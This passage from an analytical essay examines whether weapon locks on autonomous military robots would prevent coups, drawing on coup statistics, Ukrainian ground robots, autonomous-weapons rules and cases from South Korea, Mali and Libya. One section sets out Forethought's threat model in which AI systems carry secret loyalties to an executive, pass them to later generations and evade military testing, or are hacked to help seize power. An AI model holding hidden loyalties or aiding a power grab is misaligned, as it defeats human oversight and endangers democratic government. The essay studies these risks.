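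The strength of the civilian opposition also seems to matter. In *Repression after Coups*, Aaskoven and Bjørnskov studied Latin America and the Caribbean since 1920 and found that repression rises most when plotters overthrow a left-wing government. They argue that organizations that can bring large crowds into the streets often back such governments. New rulers who fear those crowds have more reason to use force against them.

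### What "little shooting" can fairly mean

The argument about weapon locks depends on plotters usually winning with little firing. Judging by death tolls, many coups fit that description. Of the 155 African attempts with a known toll, 110 killed fewer than ten people, and the share was 71 percent among both successes and failures. But 15 of the 155 attempts killed at least 100 people.

Death counts are an imperfect measure of how often soldiers shoot during coups. In Mali in 2020, soldiers fired into the air before detaining President Keita. Those shots would not appear in a death count, although a weapon lock could have prevented them. An attempt with no deaths may have involved hundreds of rounds, or none. The argument depends on how often plotters fire their weapons, which nobody seems to have recorded. Even a record of every shot would not show whether a coup without firing succeeded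 because others feared that the plotters would fire.

The phrase is also more accurate when senior officers move against a military ruler who can expect to retire safely than when junior officers attack a civilian dictator who expects prison or death. It applies only to taking power. Myanmar's generals, for example, needed very little shooting to remove the government but a great deal to suppress the opposition that followed.

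## What autonomous forces could contribute to a coup

In the coups described so far, soldiers stood where people could see them, blocked routes, guarded or detained people, kept watch, carried troops and supplies, and disrupted communications. Autonomous forces might be able to do this work too, and the argument about weapon locks assumes that they could.

Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, whose army uses uncrewed ground vehicles in its war with Russia, and from police forces that have bought robots. Most of these machines are remote-controlled, so they are better evidence of what a machine can physically do than of what it can do unsupervised.

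### Carrying supplies and keeping watch

Machines already carry supplies on a large scale. Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026 (The Decoder), more than 25,000 in August alone (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*) and 31,398 in October (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*). Some of these were combat missions, but many robots bring food and ammunition to the front and evacuate the wounded, which is still far from moving a battalion across a capital.

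Some robots can now drive themselves. Mukhina reported in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (2026) that one covered almost 20 kilometers with nobody steering. The troops had scanned the route beforehand, and the crew watched for mines and Russian drones during the drive.

RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that wheels and tracks limit where robots can go, and that few enemy strongpoints can be reached by paved road. Ministries usually can, so terrain would hinder robots less in a capital than at the front. City traffic poses other difficulties, though Waymo's driverless taxis were already moving through London in the spring of 2026.

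Machines can also keep watch, though it is easier for them to monitor a junction than to find an official who has gone into hiding. At the Hangzhou Marathon in November 2026, a humanoid robot with cameras and a laser scanner monitored intersections and patrolled preset routes, according to the company's account in Zhang (2026), *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*. In Ukraine, aerial drones detect enemy movement and relay it to the operators of ground robots.

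### Blocking routes and entering buildings

Ukrainian engineers use a six-wheeled robot to lay wire barriers at the front, as Udinmwen (2026) describes in *Ukraine uses new unspooling ground drones for dangerous frontline wire work*. In 2025, another robot, armed with a heavy machine gun, defended a contested intersection for 45 days. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) puts the price of such a vehicle at $10,000 to $30,000.

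The robot relied on operators in a shelter and on drones that watched the area continuously. It needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, which comes to about 22 times over the mission. It held the intersection by shooting, and *Our terminator* (2025), from the Ukrainian military outlet ArmyInform, credits its machine-gun fire with stopping every attempt to break through. A roadblock in a coup may have to last only a few hours, against soldiers who would rather not fight, so the Ukrainian robot's task was both harder and different in kind.

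*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that the use of ground robots to hold and retake positions sped up in the six months before September 2026. In one case, operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots to kill five Russian soldiers hiding in a few buildings behind Ukrainian lines, without sending in troops. Larger attacks are harder to assess. Russian sources cited in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* counted 28 armed robots in a single assault in the fall of 2026 and said Russian forces had repelled it.

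Robots still struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can, according to *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This seriously limits their use in a coup, because Matthews found that plotters who capture the leader usually win, and leaders tend to be indoors. Robots could surround a palace today, but plotters would still need people to go in and arrest the leader.

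### Taking prisoners

In July 2025, Ukrainian drones and exploding ground robots struck a Russian position in the Kharkiv region, and the soldiers there surrendered when another robot approached, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the robot broadcast a message telling them to surrender or die, and that 17 men came out. An aerial drone led them to Ukrainian soldiers, who took them into custody.

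Other cases have followed. The Lowy Institute reports that three Russians surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman in January 2026. It calls this probably the first surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle, although six months earlier the Kharkiv brigade had claimed a first.

Machines can therefore accept a surrender and escort prisoners who are willing to walk. The men in Kharkiv were willing because the machines had just been killing people around them. Soldiers still had to search the prisoners and lock them up.

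Police robots have not gone even that far. Hangzhou put 15 robots on traffic duty in May 2026, but human officers still do the enforcement, according to *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026). The robots have no guns and no power of arrest. Plotters would ignore the legal limit on arrests, but a robot that can only issue warnings cannot physically stop someone from walking away.

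### Standing in public view

A machine needs almost no skill to be seen. One of the Hangzhou robots, which is 1.88 meters tall, stands at a busy intersection, swings its arms in time with the traffic, and politely warns e-bike riders without helmets, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026).

Few police forces own enough robots to have much effect on a city. Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025) counted three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots in Houston and one in Las Vegas. KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026) reported that Seattle introduced a Spot for its arson and bomb squad in November 2026. Private security robots have a poor record in the United States. A Proof News count published by 404 Media found at least 21 deployments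 since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended.

Armies are likely to be the first to have large numbers of robots. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, wants robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026. Nobody yet knows whether officers who saw a column of these robots outside a ministry would draw the same conclusions as they would from a column of tanks.

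### Disrupting communications

The evidence that autonomous forces could contribute to a coup is thinnest for communications. Jammers can cut radio links, and Ukraine has set up an electronic warfare shield over Kyiv against remotely controlled Russian drones, according to a November 2026 headline in Defense Express. But putting a jammer on a robot adds little. Jamming could also disrupt the plotters' own remote-controlled vehicles. An operator can use a fiber-optic cable instead of radio, but the cable limits the vehicle's range and can break.

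Forethought expects software to make the larger contribution. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else might break into military channels and make a coup look unstoppable, or corrupt a system that officers rely on for advice. This forecast is not based on any case from 2025 or 2026.

### Four routes to a coup with military AI

The machines in Ukraine still depend on soldiers who could refuse to take part in a coup. Forethought considers a future in which AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking, and can control robots well enough to replace soldiers completely. It describes four ways someone could use military AI to seize power.

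The first risk is a flawed command structure, in which the machines obey one person even when the orders are illegal. A head of state who is formally commander-in-chief has a credible reason to ask for such obedience. Designers may also be reluctant to let machines decide which orders are lawful, since today's military AI follows instructions and its human operators judge whether they are legal. A war or the threat of one could push a government to deploy the machines before anyone had decided whether they should refuse illegal orders.

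A second possibility is that the machines have secret loyalties. They would appear to serve the army but would answer to someone outside the chain of command, most likely an executive at the company that developed the AI. The army's own tests might come too late. If a company's AI systems did most of its research, an executive could make one generation secretly loyal and have it pass the loyalty on to the next, long before the army signed a contract. In April 2025, Forethought considered it very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, but expected it to become easier as AI took over the work of human developers.

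An outsider could also hack machines that had no such flaws, taking control of some and disabling others. The attack would have to succeed against many machines at once to matter. This would be easier if a single developer's AI had designed most of them and reused the same software, because one weakness might then give access to all of them.

The fourth route, a secret build-up, is the only one that does not require the state's military to have automated first. Raising a private army has always taken many people and a long time, so governments could expect to notice. Forethought imagines AI that does more weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and robots that then build the weapons without human workers who might report it. This route needs the most advanced technology, and the factories and their supplies of materials and power would still be hard to hide.

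The routes differ in what other officers would know before the coup. If the law openly placed the machines under the president's personal command, every commander could count them. If the machines were secretly loyal to the plotters or had been hacked, commanders would discover during the coup that the plotters had more forces than expected, and would have to guess how many more.

### Whether machines remove the need to persuade soldiers

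Coup plotters today have to convince soldiers to cooperate. Forethought says this is why military coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A machine built to obey one person would have no such loyalty, and its actions would not depend on what other units did. Forethought concludes that one person could carry out a coup with no human support, and that soldiers' reluctance to follow illegal orders would no longer protect against coups.

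RAND notes that because most of the robots in Ukraine need an operator, they do not greatly reduce the number of people an army requires. Plotters who wanted to use these robots would have to win over the operators, or at least their officer, and the mechanics who maintain the machines.

Operators may be harder to win over with a claim of victory than infantry are. An operator can survive the destruction of his robot, so backing the losing side is less physically dangerous for him. Under the earlier threshold formula, if the penalty for backing the loser is halved, the pro-government commander joins the plotters only when he thinks their chance of winning is above 60 percent, rather than 55. But the difference is small, and an operator who chose wrongly would still face prison.

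Forethought also argues that a coup would not require a fully automated military, because in the past a few battalions have been enough when they could prevent other forces from intervening. But in Singh's account, a few battalions usually succeed because the rest of the army believes they will. A few battalions of machines would need to create the same belief unless they could physically hold off everyone else. The claim that nobody needs persuading is therefore much stronger for an army made up mostly of machines than for one that has automated a few units.

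### The ten-unit example with machines

In the earlier example, the plotters held two of ten units and needed six to win. Now suppose the plotters' units are all machines, people command all the others, and the payoffs stay the same.

The table shows how the human commanders' decision changes with the number of machine units. The third column gives a commander's average benefit from joining if he thinks every number of joiners among his human colleagues is equally likely. The last column shows how likely each colleague must be to join before he joins too, assuming they all have the same independent chance of joining.

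| Machine units held by the plotters | Human units still needed | Average benefit of joining | Chance of each colleague joining that makes him join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 40 | 24% |
| 5 | 1 | 70 | 3% |
| 6 | 0 | 90 | He joins whatever he expects |

With four machine units, this is still a coordination game. If all six human commanders stay with the government, the plotters lose, and a commander who joined alone would bring them only to five units. If all six join, the plotters win. Both outcomes are equilibria, as before, but commanders now need far less confidence that others will join before they join themselves. A commander who gives each colleague a 30 percent chance of joining would stay loyal if the plotters held two units but would join if they held four.

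At five, the government can still survive, because a commander who joined alone would give the plotters a victory he doesn't want. But he will hold back only if he is almost certain that all his colleagues will too, so a rumor about one of them could be enough to bring the government down. Up to this point, automation makes announcements more powerful. At six, the plotters don't need to persuade any unit.

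Unlike some troops in Saigon in 1960, machines would not desert a losing side, so the plotters would keep those units when things went badly. But if engineers loyal to the government found a way to shut the machines down, the plotters might go from four units to none in a minute. Commanders would also have to judge whether the plotters really controlled the machines, so both sides could bluff.

Machine units can also protect a government, by the same arithmetic. If it has five that reliably obey it, plotters can never gather more than the other five, and no broadcast will help them. Rulers who fear their own officers would find this attractive. Such units would also remove an obstacle to a self-coup, since a president with six of them would not have to ask any officer to break the law.

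Even plotters with six machine units would have to win over other people. The example counts six units as victory on the assumption that everyone else then gives in. In practice, officials would have to decide whether to carry out the new rulers' orders, police officers whether to report for duty, and citizens whether to protest. Each would watch what the others were doing. Myanmar's generals met most of their resistance at this stage.

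Singh's theory would therefore still apply, but to people he did not study closely. He interviewed officers, who are few, know one another and can expect punishment for choosing wrongly. A strike by a million clerks and drivers works differently, and each of them usually risks less. Forethought thinks new rulers might eventually replace these people with AI workers too, which would weaken strikes and civil disobedience. That would require automating most of the state and the economy, a much larger task than automating six military units.

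### Mechanized armies and coup risk

Armies have replaced men with equipment before. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) examined whether armies with more armored vehicles for their size attempt more coups. There was good reason to expect this, since tanks often appear in coups and give plotters protection, speed and firepower. But officers with modern equipment might also be more content, and a failed coup could be much more destructive if both sides had tanks.

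Choulis and colleagues studied 6,153 country-years from 1979 to 2019, of which 155 had at least one coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition. They measured mechanization as the number of armored vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers. They used logistic regression and controlled for military spending, type of government, population, income, economic growth, armed conflict, nonviolent protest campaigns and the time since the last coup.

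More mechanized armies attempted fewer coups. The predicted chance of an attempt in a given year was 3.5 percent for an army with no armored vehicles and 1.8 percent for one with about three per 100 soldiers, a level that roughly a quarter of the sample exceeded. At the highest level of mechanization, the predicted chance was about 0.6 percent. Mechanization had no detectable effect on whether attempts succeeded.

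Choulis and colleagues explain the result with the coordination theory. Officers are less willing to risk a battle between armored units in a capital because it would be so destructive. Tanks also make surprise harder, since they are easy to spot, are usually based outside the city and can get stuck behind barricades. Plotters find it harder to bluff about their strength because officers know roughly how many vehicles each unit has.

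The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. Choulis and colleagues argue that officers' contentment can't fully explain the pattern, because the result holds when military spending is held constant. But an officer may be happier with new tanks than with the same money spent on barracks. Mechanization also changes slowly, so the study mostly compares different countries, and those with many tanks may have fewer coups for reasons the study doesn't control for. Including mechanization improved the model's coup forecasts only slightly. Its average score rose from 0.817 to 0.822, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and in three of ten trials the model did better without mechanization.

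The result for coup success also doesn't quite fit the theory. If mechanization makes failure worse for plotters, they should wait for better odds, and those who do act should win more often. Choulis and colleagues suggest that tanks tend to produce standoffs, which make success uncertain. The two effects might cancel out, or 155 country-years may be too few to detect a difference.

Giving an army more powerful equipment does not automatically make coups more common, and this holds for autonomous forces too. But the reasons Choulis and colleagues give apply poorly to robots. A tank's crew may be killed, and they may refuse to fire on other soldiers. If machines did most of the fighting, a failed coup would kill fewer soldiers, and officers might be more willing to risk one. Ground robots are also smaller and harder to detect than crewed vehicles. In that way they are more like infantry, which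 Choulis and colleagues think may be better suited to coups than tanks are. Officers can count a rival's tanks, but they might have no idea whom his robots would obey.

Civilians might still be able to stop autonomous forces. Crowds kept tanks from leaving their bases in Turkey in 2016, and a small robot is easier to obstruct than a tank. When one of Ukraine's combat robots got stuck in mud near the Russian border in November 2026, two local people on bicycles pulled it out with a rope, but they could as easily have left it there.

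The study also cannot show whether better equipment makes self-coups more likely, because it uses Powell and Thyne's definition, which excludes them. Yet automation may matter most in self-coups. A tank crew can refuse an illegal order from the president as well as one from a rebellious colonel, but machines with a flawed command structure would reject the colonel's order and carry out the president's.

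## Which coup actions a weapon lock would stop

The argument's fourth premise, that a weapon lock constrains only weapon release, would fail if governments asked for a broader control. The rules they have written or considered so far for autonomous weapons suggest that most would not. These rules focus on when a machine picks and attacks a target, and have little to do with machines that block a gate or follow a politician's car.

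These rules call for human judgment over an attack but do not require a weapon lock, and the human could be one of the plotters. A lock that opens only with a code from outside would be stricter, because the crew could not fire without the code even if all of them wanted to.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A system still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find and track them and control when the weapon fires.

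The directive excludes unarmed platforms, even fully autonomous ones, along with cyberspace capabilities and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. The 2012 version referred to "manned and unmanned platforms", while the 2023 version refers to "armed platforms". The American think tank CNAS (2023) interprets the change as clarifying that the policy doesn't cover unarmed vehicles such as surveillance drones. The directive therefore wouldn't cover plotters' use of self-driving trucks, unarmed drones or hacking tools.

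An armed robot at a roadblock falls under the directive because it carries a gun. But the directive mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a robot that merely stands in the road isn't using force. If the robot drives itself but a person chooses its targets, it doesn't need the special review that the directive imposes on autonomous weapons.

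That review requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirement in cases of urgent military need. The reviewers judge a type of weapon and its intended uses, but they don't decide whether a colonel sends the finished machines into the capital. They also work for the president, so they offer little protection against a self-coup.

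The directive is broader than a lock on lethal force in one respect, because it also applies to non-lethal weapons. However, any system that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment is exempt from senior review. This exemption probably covers some jammers, which plotters could use to cut off a garrison's radios.

A few of the directive's technical requirements would make some coups harder. Designers must include cybersecurity and protection against tampering, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. These measures could stop an outsider from hijacking the machines, but they would do less against a commander who controls them lawfully and then joins a plot. The directive aims to prevent "unintended" engagements, which it defines by what commanders and operators meant to attack, so an attack that a disloyal commander intended would not count as one.

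Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, not the CIA. The United States also had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control. A president planning a self-coup might well prefer to use agencies outside the department.

### The United Nations text

On September 4, 2026, a United Nations expert group adopted a description of lethal autonomous weapons after three years of talks. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to it. The description covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by its operator. Like the American definition, it depends on what a machine can do to a target.

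In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari argues that the wording could nevertheless cover some unarmed equipment. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that the weapon could not work without them. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together, so an unarmed drone that passes sightings to an armed robot might count as part of a weapon. Sari thinks states might then have to review the legality of such equipment as they do for weapons, but a legal review would not stop anyone from using the drone to watch a politician's house.

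According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks said that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. The description therefore covers an armed robot that can choose its own targets, even while it guards a gate, but the text doesn't forbid guarding the gate. At the same meeting, Turkey said for the record that it reads the text as permitting machines to navigate and protect themselves autonomously, within limits that a human has authorized.

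The December 2025 draft came closest to controlling where machines go. It recommended confining them to a defined perimeter, limiting how long and over what area they operate, and making sure someone could deactivate them in time. A perimeter that left out the capital would be a real obstacle to plotters. But the draft left these limits to states and those responsible for using the weapons. It also tied the limits to compliance with the law of armed conflict, and many coups end before anyone could call them an armed conflict.

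The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a stricter agreement, and in a working paper it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly (ICRC, 2026). This ban would matter more in a coup than most of the agreed text, since the likely targets are guards, loyalist soldiers and crowds. But like the agreed text, it concerns targeting.

The agreed text is not a treaty. The countries met again in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding one, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

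### A five-second wait before firing

In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal attacks. A human would have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon engaged a target. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified, and defensive systems that must react at once would be exempt.

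ARI chose five seconds based on research into how quickly people understand a situation. People need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of what is happening, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Five seconds is near the bottom of the useful range, and ARI does not claim that it guarantees good judgment.

The proposal is meant to prevent mistakes. ARI's main example is the Patriot air defense system, which shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After one such accident, the US Army began keeping launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. An officer later ordered units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the order automatically triggered an attack on another friendly aircraft. Standby had worked as a crude weapon lock, and it failed because the officer who lifted it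 did not know or had forgotten what would happen next.

A plotter at the controls could wait out the five-second delay and fire. The delay would help only if the operator was reluctant, since it would give a soldier a moment to stop his machine from shooting at his own army. It would not affect a machine that was blocking a road or guarding a prisoner.

ARI also wants the military to certify AI systems for robustness, oversight and explainability before it awards a contract. Good tests might expose the kind of secret loyalty Forethought describes. Certification could therefore protect against more of the actions in a coup than the five-second rule does, although ARI did not design it for that purpose.

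### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's 2024 self-coup offers a test of a weapon lock against orders that a leader actually gave. Late on December 3, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. The attempt failed within hours. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it, and 190 of the 300 members reached the chamber and voted unanimously to demand it. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and in February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

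The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had the police block the entrances to the Assembly and sent troops into the building. He told the head of the army's special forces to break down the doors and bring out the people inside, because the Assembly did not yet seem to have a quorum. Troops also entered the National Election Commission, where they took the phones of staff on duty and photographed the computer system. The defense minister told the military's counterintelligence commander to find 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker and party leaders, so that they could be arrested if necessary.

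Prosecutors also alleged that Yoon had told another general to get into the chamber even if his men had to fire their guns, which Yoon denied. They said officers had planned to detain about 30 election commission staff.

For the table, suppose that Yoon had given the same orders to machines with locked weapons, that the machines were physically able to carry them out, and that he did not have the code.

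| Order | Basis | Would a weapon lock stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Block the entrances to the Assembly | Court finding | No |
| Enter the Assembly building | Court finding | No |
| Bring lawmakers out of the chamber | Court finding | Uncertain |
| Get into the chamber even if it means shooting | Allegation | Yes, as far as the shooting |
| Enter the election commission and inspect its computers | Court finding | No |
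| Detain election commission staff | Allegation | Uncertain |
| Find 14 politicians and other figures | Court finding | No |
| Arrest them if necessary | Court finding | Uncertain |

A lock would clearly stop one of the eight orders, and that order is only alleged. It would not stop four others. The remaining three involve seizing people, which a machine could do without firing. But people who know a machine can't shoot may fight back or run away, so these orders might have failed without the threat of gunfire. Assembly staff piled up furniture against the soldiers that night even though the soldiers carried rifles.

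The order to block the entrances probably came closest to deciding the outcome. Yoon's opponents needed 151 votes. If the police had kept out 40 more of the members who voted, only 150 would have been in the chamber. Police let some members through for a time, and others climbed over the fence. Machines could have closed those gaps without firing a shot, by covering the whole perimeter and ignoring appeals to let people in.

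The Constitutional Court credited the Assembly's quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. A weapon lock would not replace that reluctance, because machines that carried out every order except the order to shoot might have been more useful to Yoon than his troops were.

Assuming that Yoon lacked the code also makes the lock look more effective. If only the president could authorize the machines' use, as with American nuclear weapons, Yoon could have unlocked them himself, and the lock would not have stopped any of the eight orders. A lock can restrain a self-coup only if someone the president cannot command holds the code.

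The case is also limited as evidence. Yoon failed, so his orders show what he thought he needed, not what works. He was trying to stop a vote, while plotters who want to remove a president have different targets. South Korean officers also did not face a rival claimant to the presidency.

### Mali and Bangladesh

The result is similar for Mali's coup of August 2020, which targeted a sitting president. A lock would clearly have stopped only the firing into the air outside President Keita's residence. It is uncertain whether a lock would have stopped his arrest, for the same reason as in South Korea. The arrest mattered more, because it led to his resignation.

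Firing into the air may have been more than a minor part of the coup, because it may have shown the people inside the house that resistance would be dangerous. If so, a lock could have made the arrest harder without blocking it directly, and counting only the orders it stops would understate its effect.

A lock could have mattered far more in Dhaka in 1975. If the attackers at President Mujib's house had been machines with locked weapons, they could have surrounded him but not shot him, and he might have had time to find an officer willing to send help. A lock would have made no difference to the plotters' tanks, which reportedly had no shells to fire.

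But Mujib's killers were soldiers with ordinary guns. A lock on an army's robots wouldn't disable the rifles of the soldiers beside them. Plotters with both robots and soldiers could use the robots to close roads and watch garrisons, and send a few trusted soldiers to do the shooting. They would need far fewer people than before, so the lock would hinder them only if they couldn't find even those few. The lock would become more valuable as armies replaced more soldiers with robots, because plotters would have fewer armed soldiers to recruit.

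### What "most" can mean

According to the argument, a weapon lock leaves untouched "most" of what autonomous forces could contribute to a coup. "Most" could refer to the number of tasks. If so, the South Korean case supports the claim only if at least one of the three uncertain orders would have worked without shooting, because the four orders already counted as workable without it are exactly half of the eight.

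Counting tasks is also somewhat arbitrary. Entering the Assembly and bringing out the lawmakers could count as one task or two, and an analyst could shrink the share that a lock stops by listing each gate separately.

It is more useful to ask how much of the machines' effect on the outcome would survive. Suppose a plot has a 10 percent chance of success without machines and a 50 percent chance with unlocked ones. The machines add 40 percentage points. If locked machines would bring the chance to 46 percent, they still add 36 points, and the lock has left 90 percent of their contribution in place. In general, the share that remains is

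(chance with locked machines − chance without machines) ÷ (chance with unlocked machines − chance without machines)

Another plot might depend on killing a president behind a strong guard. Its chance of success is again 10 percent without machines and 50 percent with unlocked ones, but only 14 percent with locked ones, so the lock leaves 10 percent of the machines' contribution. Both plots might involve eight tasks, of which a lock stops one, but they differ in whether the plotters can do without that task.

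Whether "most" is true of coups in general therefore depends on how many resemble each of these plots. Death tolls are a rough guide. In Marshall's African data, 29 percent of the attempts with a known toll killed ten people or more. If those were the plots that depended on shooting, and the rest were like the first example, a lock would on average leave most of the machines' contribution, about 67 percent.

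The 90 and 10 percent in this calculation are invented, and the death tolls could mislead in either direction. The 1963 coup in Togo would fall into the group that supposedly needed no shooting, even though the soldiers killed the president. Other coups have large tolls because of massacres after the outcome was settled. The claim about weight is plausible for coups like Mali's, but the historical record doesn't establish it for coups in general.

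### Assassinations, battles and massacres

A weapon lock can be worth having even if it leaves most of a coup's tasks unaffected, because it stops the ones that kill people. In Marshall's data, the 31 attempts that killed between one and nine people account for at most 279 deaths, while the 15 that killed at least 100 account for at least 1,500. A safeguard that prevented only those 15 would have saved more lives than one that prevented all 31 of the smaller ones.

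Plotters could use machines that fire freely to assassinate a leader, without relying on someone like the officer in Saigon in 1960 who did not want to risk killing President Diem. With a lock, they would have to find people willing to kill the leader, and some of those people might hesitate or inform on the plotters.

Locks would also make it harder for plotters to defeat loyalist units. In the earlier example of ten units, plotters who held six machine units had already won, which assumes the machines can fight. Suppose instead that a unit that can't fire counts for a third as much as one that can. The plotters' six units then count as two, and the whole army, including the four human units, counts as six. If the plotters still need 60 percent of the total, they must win over at least two of the four human commanders.

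A commander who thinks every number of joiners among the other three is equally likely still does better by joining, but only by 15 points on average, compared with 90 when the machines could fire. The coup was certain to succeed without the lock, but now the outcome depends on what the commanders expect of one another. If all four expect the others to stay loyal, the coup fails.

The case for locks is strongest when the targets are unarmed civilians. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds, and replacing them with machines that have no lock would remove that protection. If the machines had a lock, a commander who wanted them to shoot at protesters would need the agreement of whoever held the code.

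This protection could be brief. Myanmar's generals did most of their killing after they had taken power, and by that point new rulers may control the office that issues the codes. They could also force whoever holds the codes to cooperate, or give engineers months to remove the locks. A lock would have to keep working after the government that installed it had fallen. Kennedy's science adviser thought nobody could fully solve a similar problem with captured nuclear weapons.

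Locks could also hurt the side they are meant to protect. If the explosive drones that struck the rebel soldiers in Niamey in August 2026 had needed a code, and the plotters had captured the only person who had it, the government could not have used them. Giving the code to several people would reduce this danger, but it would also give plotters more people to recruit or threaten.

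## Whether occupation works without a threat to shoot

Soldiers at a palace gate seldom have to fire, but anyone approaching knows they might. Machines with locked weapons could stand at the same gate without posing that danger. If every officer knew about the lock, the machines' presence would prove little, and few people would believe an announcement that relied on it. A well-known lock could then make positioning and signaling ineffective as well as prevent firing, so the argument that it leaves most of a coup unaffected would be wrong.

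In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, AXRP host Daniel Filan suggested that plotters have to show that anyone who resists will fail, which they might do by killing people or by marching in while others are visibly too afraid to stop them. Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, answered that plotters need a credible sign of military support but may not have to shoot anybody. But in his example of how a tenth of an army could take over a country, the troops storm the buildings and threaten the key commanders. Such threats work only if the commanders think the troops can carry them out.

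### Why bloodless coups are weak evidence

A coup can be bloodless because nobody resists plotters who have loaded weapons, and fear of those weapons may have decided the outcome. In other coups, the plotters would win even if everyone knew they would not shoot. The removal of Ghana's Acheampong in 1978 looks like an example, since nearly all the senior commanders had already turned against him. Coups by plotters who are unable to shoot are much rarer, because plotters are usually soldiers.

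Machines with locks on lethal force resemble plotters who cannot shoot. The objection that occupation depends on a threat to shoot applies to these machines only if onlookers also know they can't fire. De Bruin found that just under half of coup attempts were deadly, but this doesn't show that occupation works without such a threat, because troops could presumably have fired in nearly all of the attempts without deaths.

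### Libya, 1969

On September 1, 1969, junior officers led by Muammar Qaddafi overthrew King Idris of Libya while he was abroad. *Libya* (First, 1974) reports that the plotters in Tripoli were "acutely short of ammunition". They took the city with armored car units that were out on a night training exercise. The commander of the local security force responded by telling a British technician to set up missiles, which would have taken at least a day.

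In the east of the country, the plotters secured their weapons first. The king's main protection was the Cyrenaica Defence Force, which had tanks and other heavy weapons at Gurnada camp. In *قصة الثورة* ("The Story of the Revolution"), Qaddafi (2007) wrote that he was anxious to avoid fighting this force and planned to surround it. He and his colleagues marked on a map where they would put the weapons for the siege.

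According to First, a group under Lieutenant Colonel Musa Ahmed drove to the camp at Gurnada in Land Rovers and Volkswagens, disarmed the guards at the gate and seized the arsenal. The duty officer, who belonged to Ahmed's tribe, had already called off an alert and ordered his men to hand in their weapons. One man died in a brief exchange of fire and about 15 were wounded. The plotters moved on Benghazi and Tripoli only after securing the camp, and First thinks the coup could not have succeeded otherwise.

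Onlookers knew very little about this. First's account mentions nobody outside the plot who had heard of the ammunition shortage in Tripoli. Most people did not even know who was leading the coup. George Lane, who ran the American embassy's branch office in Benghazi, recalled in ADST's oral history *Qaddafi the Man and His Rise to Power* (2013) that this remained unclear for two weeks. On the first morning, he asked a lieutenant directing traffic outside the television station for his name. The lieutenant said he was Muammar Qaddafi, and Lane learned only later that this was the leader.

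Early broadcasts named a colonel as head of the new government, although he was out of the country and had nothing to do with the coup. Lane believed that Qaddafi had spread the rumor himself, because opposition would have sprung up everywhere if people had known a 27-year-old lieutenant was taking over. According to another theory, which First reports, officers at the Tripoli station had simply guessed. At the end of the first week, Time's *Textbook Coup in a Desert Kingdom* still said that the Cyrenaican force, with more than 6,000 men, might be fighting back.

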